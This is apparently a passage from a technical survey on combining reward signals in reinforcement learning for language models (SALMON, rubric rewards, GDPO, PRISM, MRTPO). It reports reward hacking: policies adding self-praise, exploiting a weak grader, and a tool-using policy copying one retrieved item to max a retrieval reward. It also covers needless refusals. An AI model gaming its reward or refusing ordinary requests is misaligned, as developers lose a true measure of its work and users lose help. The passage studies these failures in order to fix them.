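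The reference must also suit the prompt, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary for each prompt. When Wang and colleagues used a reference of 0 for every prompt, results were worse than with raw scores. Subtracting a proper reference without the log-sigmoid step changed nothing. For harmlessness alone, they used the score of a stock refusal as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the scores.

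When they combined the two rewards, they used medians as the reference values for best-of-n. For PPO, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile because the best weighted sum of the raw rewards had given helpfulness slightly more weight. The developer still has to decide how to trade helpfulness against safety, but "better than three quarters of the policy's current answers" is easier to interpret than a weight of 0.6.

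A scorer that already outputs a probability needs no reference. If a well-calibrated judge gives an answer a 0.9 probability of being safe, the developer can use log 0.9 directly as the safety reward.

### Changing the reward model's instructions during training

Neither method helps with a bad habit that nobody foresaw. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a reward model that reads a list of principles along with the prompt and the answer, so the developer can change its preferences in the middle of training by writing a sentence.

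To train the reward model, the researchers first had a language model compare pairs of answers under one principle at a time. They then gave the reward model each pair with a random selection of principles, some turned into their opposites, and took the label from the principle on which the two answers differed most. The same pair could therefore have opposite labels under different principles, so the reward model had to learn to use the principles when scoring answers.

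In early training runs, the policy learned to raise its score by giving vague advice instead of a solution, praising its own answer, and adding unrequested teaching examples. The researchers wrote a principle against each habit and kept the same reward model. They also tested the reward model on pairs of answers with a sentence of self-praise added as a trap. The table shows how often it chose the right answer under different principles, compared with an ordinary reward model from the same project that reads no principles.

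| Principles | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| Safety | 59.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
| Against the three habits | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |
| None (ordinary reward model) | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |

The new principles raised accuracy on the self-praise trap from 17.3% with the helpfulness principles to 89.8%, and did little harm elsewhere. But 89.8% is higher than the model's accuracy on ordinary pairs, so it was probably rejecting whichever answer contained self-praise and not comparing the rest of the text. That is enough to stop self-praise, but it doesn't show that the model had become a better judge of quality. Someone also had to notice the self-praise before writing principles against it. The ordinary reward model was much harder to fool than the instructable one with helpfulness principles, so the ability to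 follow instructions may have introduced a new weakness.

Written principles improved safety less. When Sun and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with harmlessness principles, its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmlessness rose from 0.91 to 0.93, while its helpfulness score fell from 0.90 to 0.86. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.95 on harmlessness. The researchers suggest that their training prompts may have contained too few dangerous requests. They also count their final model as using no human preference labels, although the reward model's early training reused 160,000 existing human preference pairs.

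### What newer work on rubrics found

*SALMON* needed a specially trained reward model to apply a list of criteria, but any capable general language model can now do this. In a common formula, given in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. This is close to OpenAI's method, except that there is no underlying reward model and someone sets the weights by hand instead of fitting them.

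It also brings back the problem that the log-sigmoid transformation was meant to solve. Suppose a rubric has a safety criterion with a weight of 2 and eight others with a weight of 1 each. A dangerous answer that meets the other eight gets 0.8, while a refusal that meets only the safety criterion gets 0.2. Policies also fail in the opposite way, by using stock safety phrases instead of helping. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives this as an example of "criterion bleeding", in which a policy satisfies one criterion at the expense of another.

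Multiplying the checks prevents success on one from making up for failure on another. A baseline in *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on agents that use software tools, multiplies different checks for each kind of request. On a harmful request, the agent earns a reward only if it refuses and uses no tool. Like OpenAI's rules, this baseline requires somebody to label the requests first.

Newer experiments support OpenAI's emphasis on a strong grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical and science questions. Either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b graded its answers against a rubric. At regular intervals, the researchers counted the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied but three leading models unanimously rejected.

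| Grader in training | Agreement with the three models before training | Rejected, medical | Rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% (medical), 76% (science) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% (both) | 15–21% | 19–28% |

By the end of training, the policy was mostly learning to exploit the weaker grader's mistakes. The stronger grader reduced this but didn't eliminate it. In over a third of all cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader accepted an answer that covered only some of them. This supports OpenAI's practice of giving the grader one simple statement at a time.

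The same study suggests that writing down the criteria may not be enough to control what the policy learns. Even with the stronger grader, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original policy. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The criteria in these datasets all rewarded answers for including something, so none penalised a long answer full of doubtful claims. OpenAI's rules include many prohibitions, and its helpfulness reward model still judges everything the rules leave out. That combination might reduce the problem, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it.

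Several projects try to find or close such gaps. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the policy never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. *SALMON* (2023) similarly drew three principles at random for each prompt. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives judges known biases so that researchers can see when a policy starts to exploit them.

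Needless refusals also remain a problem, and simply penalising all refusals can make answers less safe. *AMARIS* (2026), a system that revises rubrics during training and records what happened, includes a medical case in which a general penalty on refusals led to overly direct answers about risky drug doses. The system then proposed penalising refusals only when the request was clearly harmless and the answer offered no next step. OpenAI's separate rules for each kind of request are based on the same reasoning.

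Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also reward helpfulness and safety on separate prompts. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of the scores from an existing Skywork reward model and a GPT-5-mini judge. On harmful prompts, a moderation service scores the safety of the final answer. Unusually, they add a second reward on harmful prompts for reasoning that explores the dangerous reading of the request before the policy answers. This is meant to make the policy work out what the user wants instead of refusing as soon as it sees an alarming word.

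When the reasoning and safety rewards were added together and the total was applied to everything the policy wrote, its reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and its answers to those prompts became less helpful. Training became stable only when the reasoning reward applied to the reasoning and the safety reward to the answer. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model balanced safety against needless refusals about as well as an earlier 7-billion-parameter model.

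## Training on several rewards at once

Researchers still usually combine several rewards by adding them, as Kim and Kumar did at first, and GRPO then computes its advantages from the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) showed that using the total discards some of what the separate scorers measured, and proposed a small change to the advantage formula.

### What GRPO loses in the sum

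Suppose a policy writes two answers to a prompt and two scorers each give every answer 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the second answer met one more requirement than the first. If they are 0 and 2, it met two more. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the version in the earlier examples. That version would give −1 and +1.)

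GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, applies the GRPO formula to each reward separately and only then adds:

combined advantage = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂

A₁ is the advantage from reward 1 alone, and A₂ is the advantage from reward 2 alone. The weights w₁ and w₂ default to 1. The table compares GRPO, GRPO without the division, and GDPO.

| Totals | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | GRPO | GRPO, no division | GDPO |
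|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |

The last step divides every combined advantage by the standard deviation over the whole batch of prompts. This keeps the updates from growing as the developer adds rewards. Every advantage in the batch is divided by the same number, so the answer that met two more requirements still gets twice the advantage. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

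In this small example, leaving out the division works just as well as GDPO. Liu and colleagues reply that GDPO distinguishes many more combinations when there are more answers or more rewards. That isn't necessarily an advantage, since adding a random number to each score would also produce more distinct values.

For reused scorers, GDPO is probably more useful because it removes each scorer's zero point and scale before adding the scores, so a downloaded reward model with unusually wide gaps between its scores can't dominate the total.

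### Two rewards that pull in opposite directions

Separate normalisation doesn't help when two equally weighted rewards are exact opposites. Suppose reward 1 gives three answers 1, 1 and 0, and reward 2 gives them 0, 0 and 1. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's are also zero, because the two normalised rewards cancel for each answer, although Liu and colleagues use this example to argue that they would be non-zero.

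| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1, normalised | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.15 |
| Reward 2, normalised | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.15 |
| Combined advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each reward has non-zero values on its own, and that may be what they meant, but the update uses their sum, which is zero. The values also cancel whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every answer in the group, because each answer is then as far above one reward's mean as it is below the other's. With two 0-or-1 rewards, GDPO gives no signal in any group where GRPO gives none.

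GDPO does behave better if the weights differ slightly. With weights of 1 and 0.9, the weighted totals are 1, 1 and 0.9. GRPO scales this small difference up to advantages of +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15, the same as reward 1 would produce alone. GDPO gives +0.06, +0.06 and −0.12 before the batch step, so the preference stays small compared with those for other prompts.

However, GDPO also gives the rewards relative weights that the developer didn't choose. If a share p of the answers in a group earn a 0-or-1 reward, the normalised gap between earning and missing it is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The gap is 2 when half the answers earn the reward and 4.1 when 15 of 16 do.

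For example, a model might write 16 answers to a maths problem, with one reward for being correct and one for staying under a length limit, both weighted at 1. Eight answers are correct, and one of those eight is the only answer over the limit. GRPO gives this long, correct answer an advantage of −0.88, the same as the short, wrong ones. GDPO gives it −2.87 and the wrong ones −0.74, so GDPO discourages the long, correct answer almost four times as strongly as each wrong one. A developer who cares mainly about correctness might not want that.

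### Results on tools, maths and code

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 policies for tool calling on 4,000 examples. One reward, either 0 or 1, scored the format of the output. The other, from −3 to 3, scored the policy's tool calls against reference calls. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Policy | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None (before training) | 17.9 | 4.7 |
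| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B | GRPO, no division | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3B | None (before training) | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

Without division by the group's standard deviation, the policy never learned the format. This may be because the format reward has a smaller scale than the correctness reward. When all the answers in a group have similar tool calls, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it magnifies a difference in format reward. Without the division, that difference is at most 1, while correctness rewards in other groups can differ by up to 6.

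The maths experiments involved a trade-off between accuracy and length. Three policies that write long chains of reasoning earned one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table averages the published results of five tests.

| Policy | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7 | 51.8 | 55.0 | 63.1% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
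| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 54.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.8 | 70.6 | 70.9 | 33.4% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Both methods made the answers much shorter. GDPO was clearly more accurate than GRPO only with the smallest policy, whose GRPO run began to deteriorate after about 400 of 500 steps. On AIME, the hardest test, GDPO beat GRPO by 2.3 to 6.3 points, but every trained policy was less accurate than before training, evidently because the length limit curbed the long reasoning that helps on such problems. AIME has only 30 problems, and these results, unlike those for tool calling, don't come from repeated training runs.

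For programming, the rewards were the share of tests passed, a length reward that only fully correct programs could earn, and, in some runs, a point for code that ran without errors. The results are averages over four benchmarks.

| Rewards | Method | Tests passed | Over the limit | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and length | GRPO | 60.9 | 12.3 | 21.0 |
| Tests and length | GDPO | 63.4 | 12.1 | 19.6 |
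| Tests, length and errors | GRPO | 61.9 | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| Tests, length and errors | GDPO | 62.0 | 12.1 | 12.8 |

With two rewards, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO. With three, it passed the same number as GRPO, but it kept to the length limit more often and its programs crashed slightly less. Adding the third reward made GDPO's programs more likely to run but did not improve their chance of being correct.

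Other teams have found smaller gains or none. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GDPO beat GRPO by 2.0 and 0.6 points for two policies writing database queries, but by only 0.3 and 0.1 points on instructions with many constraints. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on helpfulness and safety scores and found that GDPO did no better than a plain sum. GDPO takes almost no extra compute and seems a sensible default, but it doesn't solve the problem of conflicting rewards.

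### Why lowering a weight may not change the priority

In the maths runs, the policy learned the easier reward first. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned nearly all the available length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. To address this, Liu and colleagues tried giving length a smaller weight with DeepSeek-R1-7B. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and set the weight on length to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.

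Reducing it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. The policy's answers clearly started getting longer again only at 0.25.

Lowering a reward's weight makes training push less strongly towards that goal, but the policy can still reach it fully. For example, when short responses are rewarded, stopping early earns the length reward for certain, while more reasoning only improves the chance of a correct answer. As long as the length reward outweighs that improvement, responses keep getting shorter, though more slowly.

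GRPO can also cancel the weight altogether. If all the answers to a problem are wrong, they differ only in length, so each total is either 0 or the length weight. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the same advantages whether that weight is 1 or 0.01. GDPO avoids this by applying the weights after normalising. Liu and colleagues' setup filters out some uninformative groups, which may have made such cancellation rarer in their runs. GDPO's policies also barely responded to moderate changes in the weight, which suggests that the difference in difficulty was the larger problem.

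### Paying the easier reward only after the harder one

A more reliable way to set a priority is to make the easier reward conditional on the harder one. In the maths task, the length reward is then 1 only if the answer is both short enough and correct.

| Answer | Total, separate rewards | Total, conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
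| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

With separate rewards for correctness and brevity, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one. If brevity is rewarded only when the answer is correct, a short wrong answer earns nothing, so the policy can't make up for a wrong answer by being brief. The policy also gets no push towards brevity when every answer to a problem is wrong, so it can keep reasoning at length about problems it hasn't yet learned to solve. HERO gives its verifier priority in a similar way.

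The table shows what this did to DeepSeek-R1-7B.

| Length reward | Method | Accuracy, five tests | Over the limit, five tests | Accuracy, AIME | Over the limit, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 68.0 | 54.2% | 55.4 | 85.6% |
| Separate | GRPO | 68.3 | 0.9% | 50.2 | 2.1% |
| Separate | GDPO | 68.9 | 0.2% | 53.1 | 0.2% |
| Conditional | GRPO | 68.3 | 10.7% | 53.3 | 29.2% |
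| Conditional | GDPO | 70.3 | 4.9% | 57.7 | 12.3% |

With the condition and GDPO, the policy was more accurate on AIME than before training and still kept most answers within the limit. With GRPO, the condition made answers longer but did not raise average accuracy. The condition also let a developer adjust the balance in small steps, because lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long answers.

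Giving a second reward only when the verifier accepts an answer makes the verifier's mistakes more harmful. If a strict checker rejects a correct answer because of its format, the answer loses both rewards. The developer also has to decide which goal comes first, which isn't always possible. For example, it isn't obvious whether to reward helpfulness only when an answer is safe, or safety only when it is helpful.

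Some tasks need a more even balance between rewards than maths does. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple, trained models to describe images, using existing language models as judges. The first reward was the share of a caption's claims that were true and referred to something visible, the second was the share of a reference caption's content that the caption covered, and the third was the quality of its language. A policy can raise the first reward by writing too little and the second by writing too much. The researchers therefore gave the language reward only when the caption's length was between a minimum and a maximum set relative to the reference caption.

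They combined the rewards using GDPO's normalisation and compared the resulting model with CapRL, an earlier model trained to write captions useful for answering questions. Both models started from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. CapRL raised the score on a question-answering test from 70.0 to 82.6, but its captions became three times as long, and its score in comparisons with other models' captions fell from −34.0 to −50.6. The model trained on the combined rewards scored 75.0 and −3.8. Its gain on the question-answering test was less than half of CapRL's, but its captions did much better in direct comparison, so which model is better depends on what the captions are for.

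### When each reward works and the combination fails

A survey by Zhang and colleagues describes failures that occur even though every scorer does what its designers intended. In one case, from *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy to answer questions using Freebase, a large database of facts. The policy had four commands, which listed either an item's relations or the items linked to it by a given relation. Most questions required several steps, such as finding a film's director and then where that person studied.

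The reward was

0.25 × answer + 0.50 × command use + 0.25 × retrieval.

The retrieval part was the share of the policy's calls that returned at least one item appearing word for word in its final answer. It was meant to stop the policy from answering from memory, and a program could check it without mistakes.

Over the first 250 steps, the share of questions that the policy answered correctly with an item it had retrieved rose from 3.8% to 9.6%. Over the next 50 steps, that share fell to zero, and the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 39.5% to zero. The average number of calls per question dropped from three to one because the policy had learned to make one call, copy an item from the result into its answer, and stop. All four training runs, each with a different random seed, collapsed in this way.

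Copying can earn more than an honest attempt under this formula. Suppose an honest policy needs three calls to reach the right answer, and only the last one returns the item in question. Its retrieval share is then 1/3, worth 0.08 points. A correct answer earns another 0.25, but if the policy succeeds only 40% of the time, that adds 0.10 on average, for a total of about 0.18. A policy that makes one call and copies whatever comes back gets the full 0.25 for retrieval. Both totals leave out the points for command use.

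GDPO might not have prevented this, since copying gets the highest possible retrieval score however the score is normalised. Giving the retrieval reward only for correct answers would have prevented it, because copying a random item would then earn nothing.

Sun and Kazakov tried seven reward designs, several of them meant to fix the previous one. A design with four equal parts, including points for valid calls and for consistent reasoning, produced a policy that made exactly one call per question, using a command that never came back empty. It got 32.5% of the questions right, but only one of its 3,531 answers was correct and also contained a retrieved item. Sun and Kazakov got their best result, 40.0%, by retraining the original model on 14,082 of its own successful, tool-using solutions and then restarting reinforcement learning without the retrieval reward.

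In the survey's other example, which concerns images, adding a reward for citing visual evidence made reward hacking worse when a program checked for keywords, but helped in a setting where a vision-language model was the judge. Whether an extra reward is safe therefore depends on the other rewards and on how it is checked, so it needs a trial run even if each scorer has passed its own tests.

### Combining policies instead of rewards

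Liang and colleagues argue that merging the rewards before the update causes problems because one policy then has to learn a compromise. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and combines the policies during generation. It also trains a single negative policy to imitate answers that score poorly on at least one reward.

Separate models would take too much memory, so PRISM uses one language model with a different learned prefix for each policy. A prefix is a short series of vectors that the model reads together with the prompt. Before choosing each token, the model computes a score for every possible next token, called a logit, once with each prefix. With two rewards, PRISM combines them as

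combined logit = α₁ × logit₁ + α₂ × logit₂ − γ × negative logit,

where α₁ + α₂ − γ = 1.

Suppose α₁ and α₂ are both 0.525 and γ is 0.05. One candidate token has a logit of 4 from the helpfulness policy, 0 from the safety policy and 4 from the negative policy. Another has logits of 2.5, 2.5 and 0. The combined logits are 1.9 and 2.6, so the second token is about twice as probable as the first, although under the helpfulness policy alone the first would be about 4.5 times as probable as the second. Like adding the log-sigmoids of safety and helpfulness scores, combining the logits this way favours tokens that are acceptable on both counts.

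During training, the combined policy generates the answers, and each reward updates the shared model and its own prefix. The negative policy updates only its prefix, so bad answers don't change the shared model. In the example with two opposite rewards, the rewards don't cancel out before the update, because each gives its own policy a full set of advantages. But the updates can still conflict in the weights the policies share, which are almost all of them.

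Liang and colleagues tested PRISM on two sets of science questions, with one reward for format and one for accuracy. The table shows results averaged over the two sets.

| Policy | Format, GDPO | Format, PRISM | Accuracy, GDPO | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 53.4 | 88.3 | 48.1 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 88.2 | 93.7 | 52.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 92.9 | 93.6 | 56.4 | 58.0 |

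Most of the improvement was in format, and it was large only for the policy that hadn't learned the format under GDPO. The paper reports an overall lead of 8.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but this seems to be a miscalculation. One of PRISM's averages for this model doesn't follow the formula that fits all the other rows in the table. Recalculating it with that formula gives a lead of 2.6 points.

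The comparison with GDPO may also be unfair. Liang and colleagues describe its last step as normalising within each group, not across the batch. If their code did this, it would have removed much of GDPO's benefit, because a group with totals of 0 and 1 would again get the same advantages as a group with totals of 0 and 2.

On tool calling, PRISM got 53.5% right by the benchmark's own standard and GDPO got 52.1%. GDPO was slightly ahead by a stricter standard. On helpfulness and safety, PRISM had the highest scores on all three test sets, by small margins. The helpfulness and safety results are more relevant to reused reward models, because the rewards were continuous scores instead of rule-based checks.

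PRISM also lets the developer choose the balance after training. In a test with three rewards, one had a weight of 0.55 and the other two had 0.25 each. The model had the best accuracy, the best format or the longest reasoning, depending on which reward had the larger weight. A company could use this to offer a more cautious and a less cautious version of the same model. The trade-off remains, but the developer can see the results before choosing.

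The main drawback is that every reply takes more compute. With three rewards, the model has to process each token four times, even when users talk to it after training. It can do this in parallel, so replies needn't take much longer, but computation and the memory needed to store the conversation grow about fourfold.

### Assigning each reward to the tokens it concerns

Some conflicts between rewards disappear if each reward affects only the relevant part of the output. Suppose a policy writes a database query in the right format but selects the wrong column. GDPO adds the credit for the format to the penalty for the wrong result and applies the sum to every token, so it discourages the correct format along with the mistake. Kim and Kumar avoided this by applying one reward to the reasoning and the other to the answer. Zhai and colleagues' method, MRTPO, is meant to find the tokens relevant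 to each reward automatically.

The method uses the information behind each verifier's verdict, written as text. For a database query, this is the required format, the error message from the database and the reference query. The policy doesn't see this information while writing its answer. Afterwards, the method runs the model on the finished answer with all the information in the prompt, then once more for each reward with that reward's information left out. If leaving out the reference query changes the model's prediction at some token, that token is relevant to the reward that uses the reference query.

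The relevance q of a token is the distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities, from 0 (identical) to 1. The token's weight for that reward is

weight = 0.5 + 0.5 × (q / average q in the answer).

The weights average 1, so each reward keeps its total influence on the answer. For example, the format advantage might be +0.7 and the result advantage −1.0, with a token's relevance either three times the average or zero.

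| Token | Format part | Result part | MRTPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format tag | 2 × 0.7 = +1.4 | 0.5 × −1.0 = −0.5 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Wrong column | 0.5 × 0.7 = +0.35 | 2 × −1.0 = −2.0 | −1.65 | −0.3 |

(The figures leave out the batch step.) MRTPO encourages the tag and strongly discourages the wrong column, while GDPO mildly discourages both.

Zhai and colleagues tested it on six policies and averaged the results over several training runs. For tool calling, the table shows one of the benchmark's two parts.

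| Task and policy | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 65.4 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Instructions with constraints, Qwen3-4B | 61.1 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| Instructions with constraints, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 | 56.7 | 57.4 |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.8 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 69.3 | 68.9 | 69.6 |

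The gains are modest but consistent. They depend on weighting the right tokens, since shuffling the weights among the tokens of each answer lowered accuracy with the larger query-writing policy from 73.2 to 71.0, below GDPO's.

They also conclude that MRTPO helps more as the number of rewards grows. Its gains of 2.4 and 3.2 points over GDPO on one test of unfamiliar constraints fit that conclusion. But the average gain across all the instruction tests was no larger than the gain on database queries, even though training used 5 to 13 rewards per prompt for instructions and only three for database queries.

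The clearest difference was in how quickly the policies learned. After ten steps of tool-calling training, the smaller policy used the right format in 97% of cases with this method, compared with 2% with GDPO and 4% with GRPO, though GDPO caught up soon afterwards. Each training step took 10% to 20% longer than with GDPO, but unlike PRISM, the method adds no overhead when the finished model is used.

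MRTPO can also learn from the group in which GDPO's advantages cancel. The first answer has advantages of +0.58 for reward 1 and −0.58 for reward 2. If a token relevant only to reward 1 has a weight of 2 for that reward and 0.5 for the other, its combined advantage is +0.87. A token relevant only to reward 2, with the weights reversed, gets −0.87. Training then keeps the part of the answer that earned the first reward and changes the part that missed the second. This works if the goals seemed to conflict only because each answer happened to meet just one of them. If both rewards depend on the same tokens, the advantages still cancel.

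The method also needs text describing what each scorer checks for. A downloaded reward model outputs only a number, so there is no such text to add or leave out. A judge with written criteria could supply some, but Zhai and colleagues tested only programmatic checks. They also note that a length limit doesn't apply to any particular token, so a length reward would have to stay spread over the whole answer, as in GDPO.
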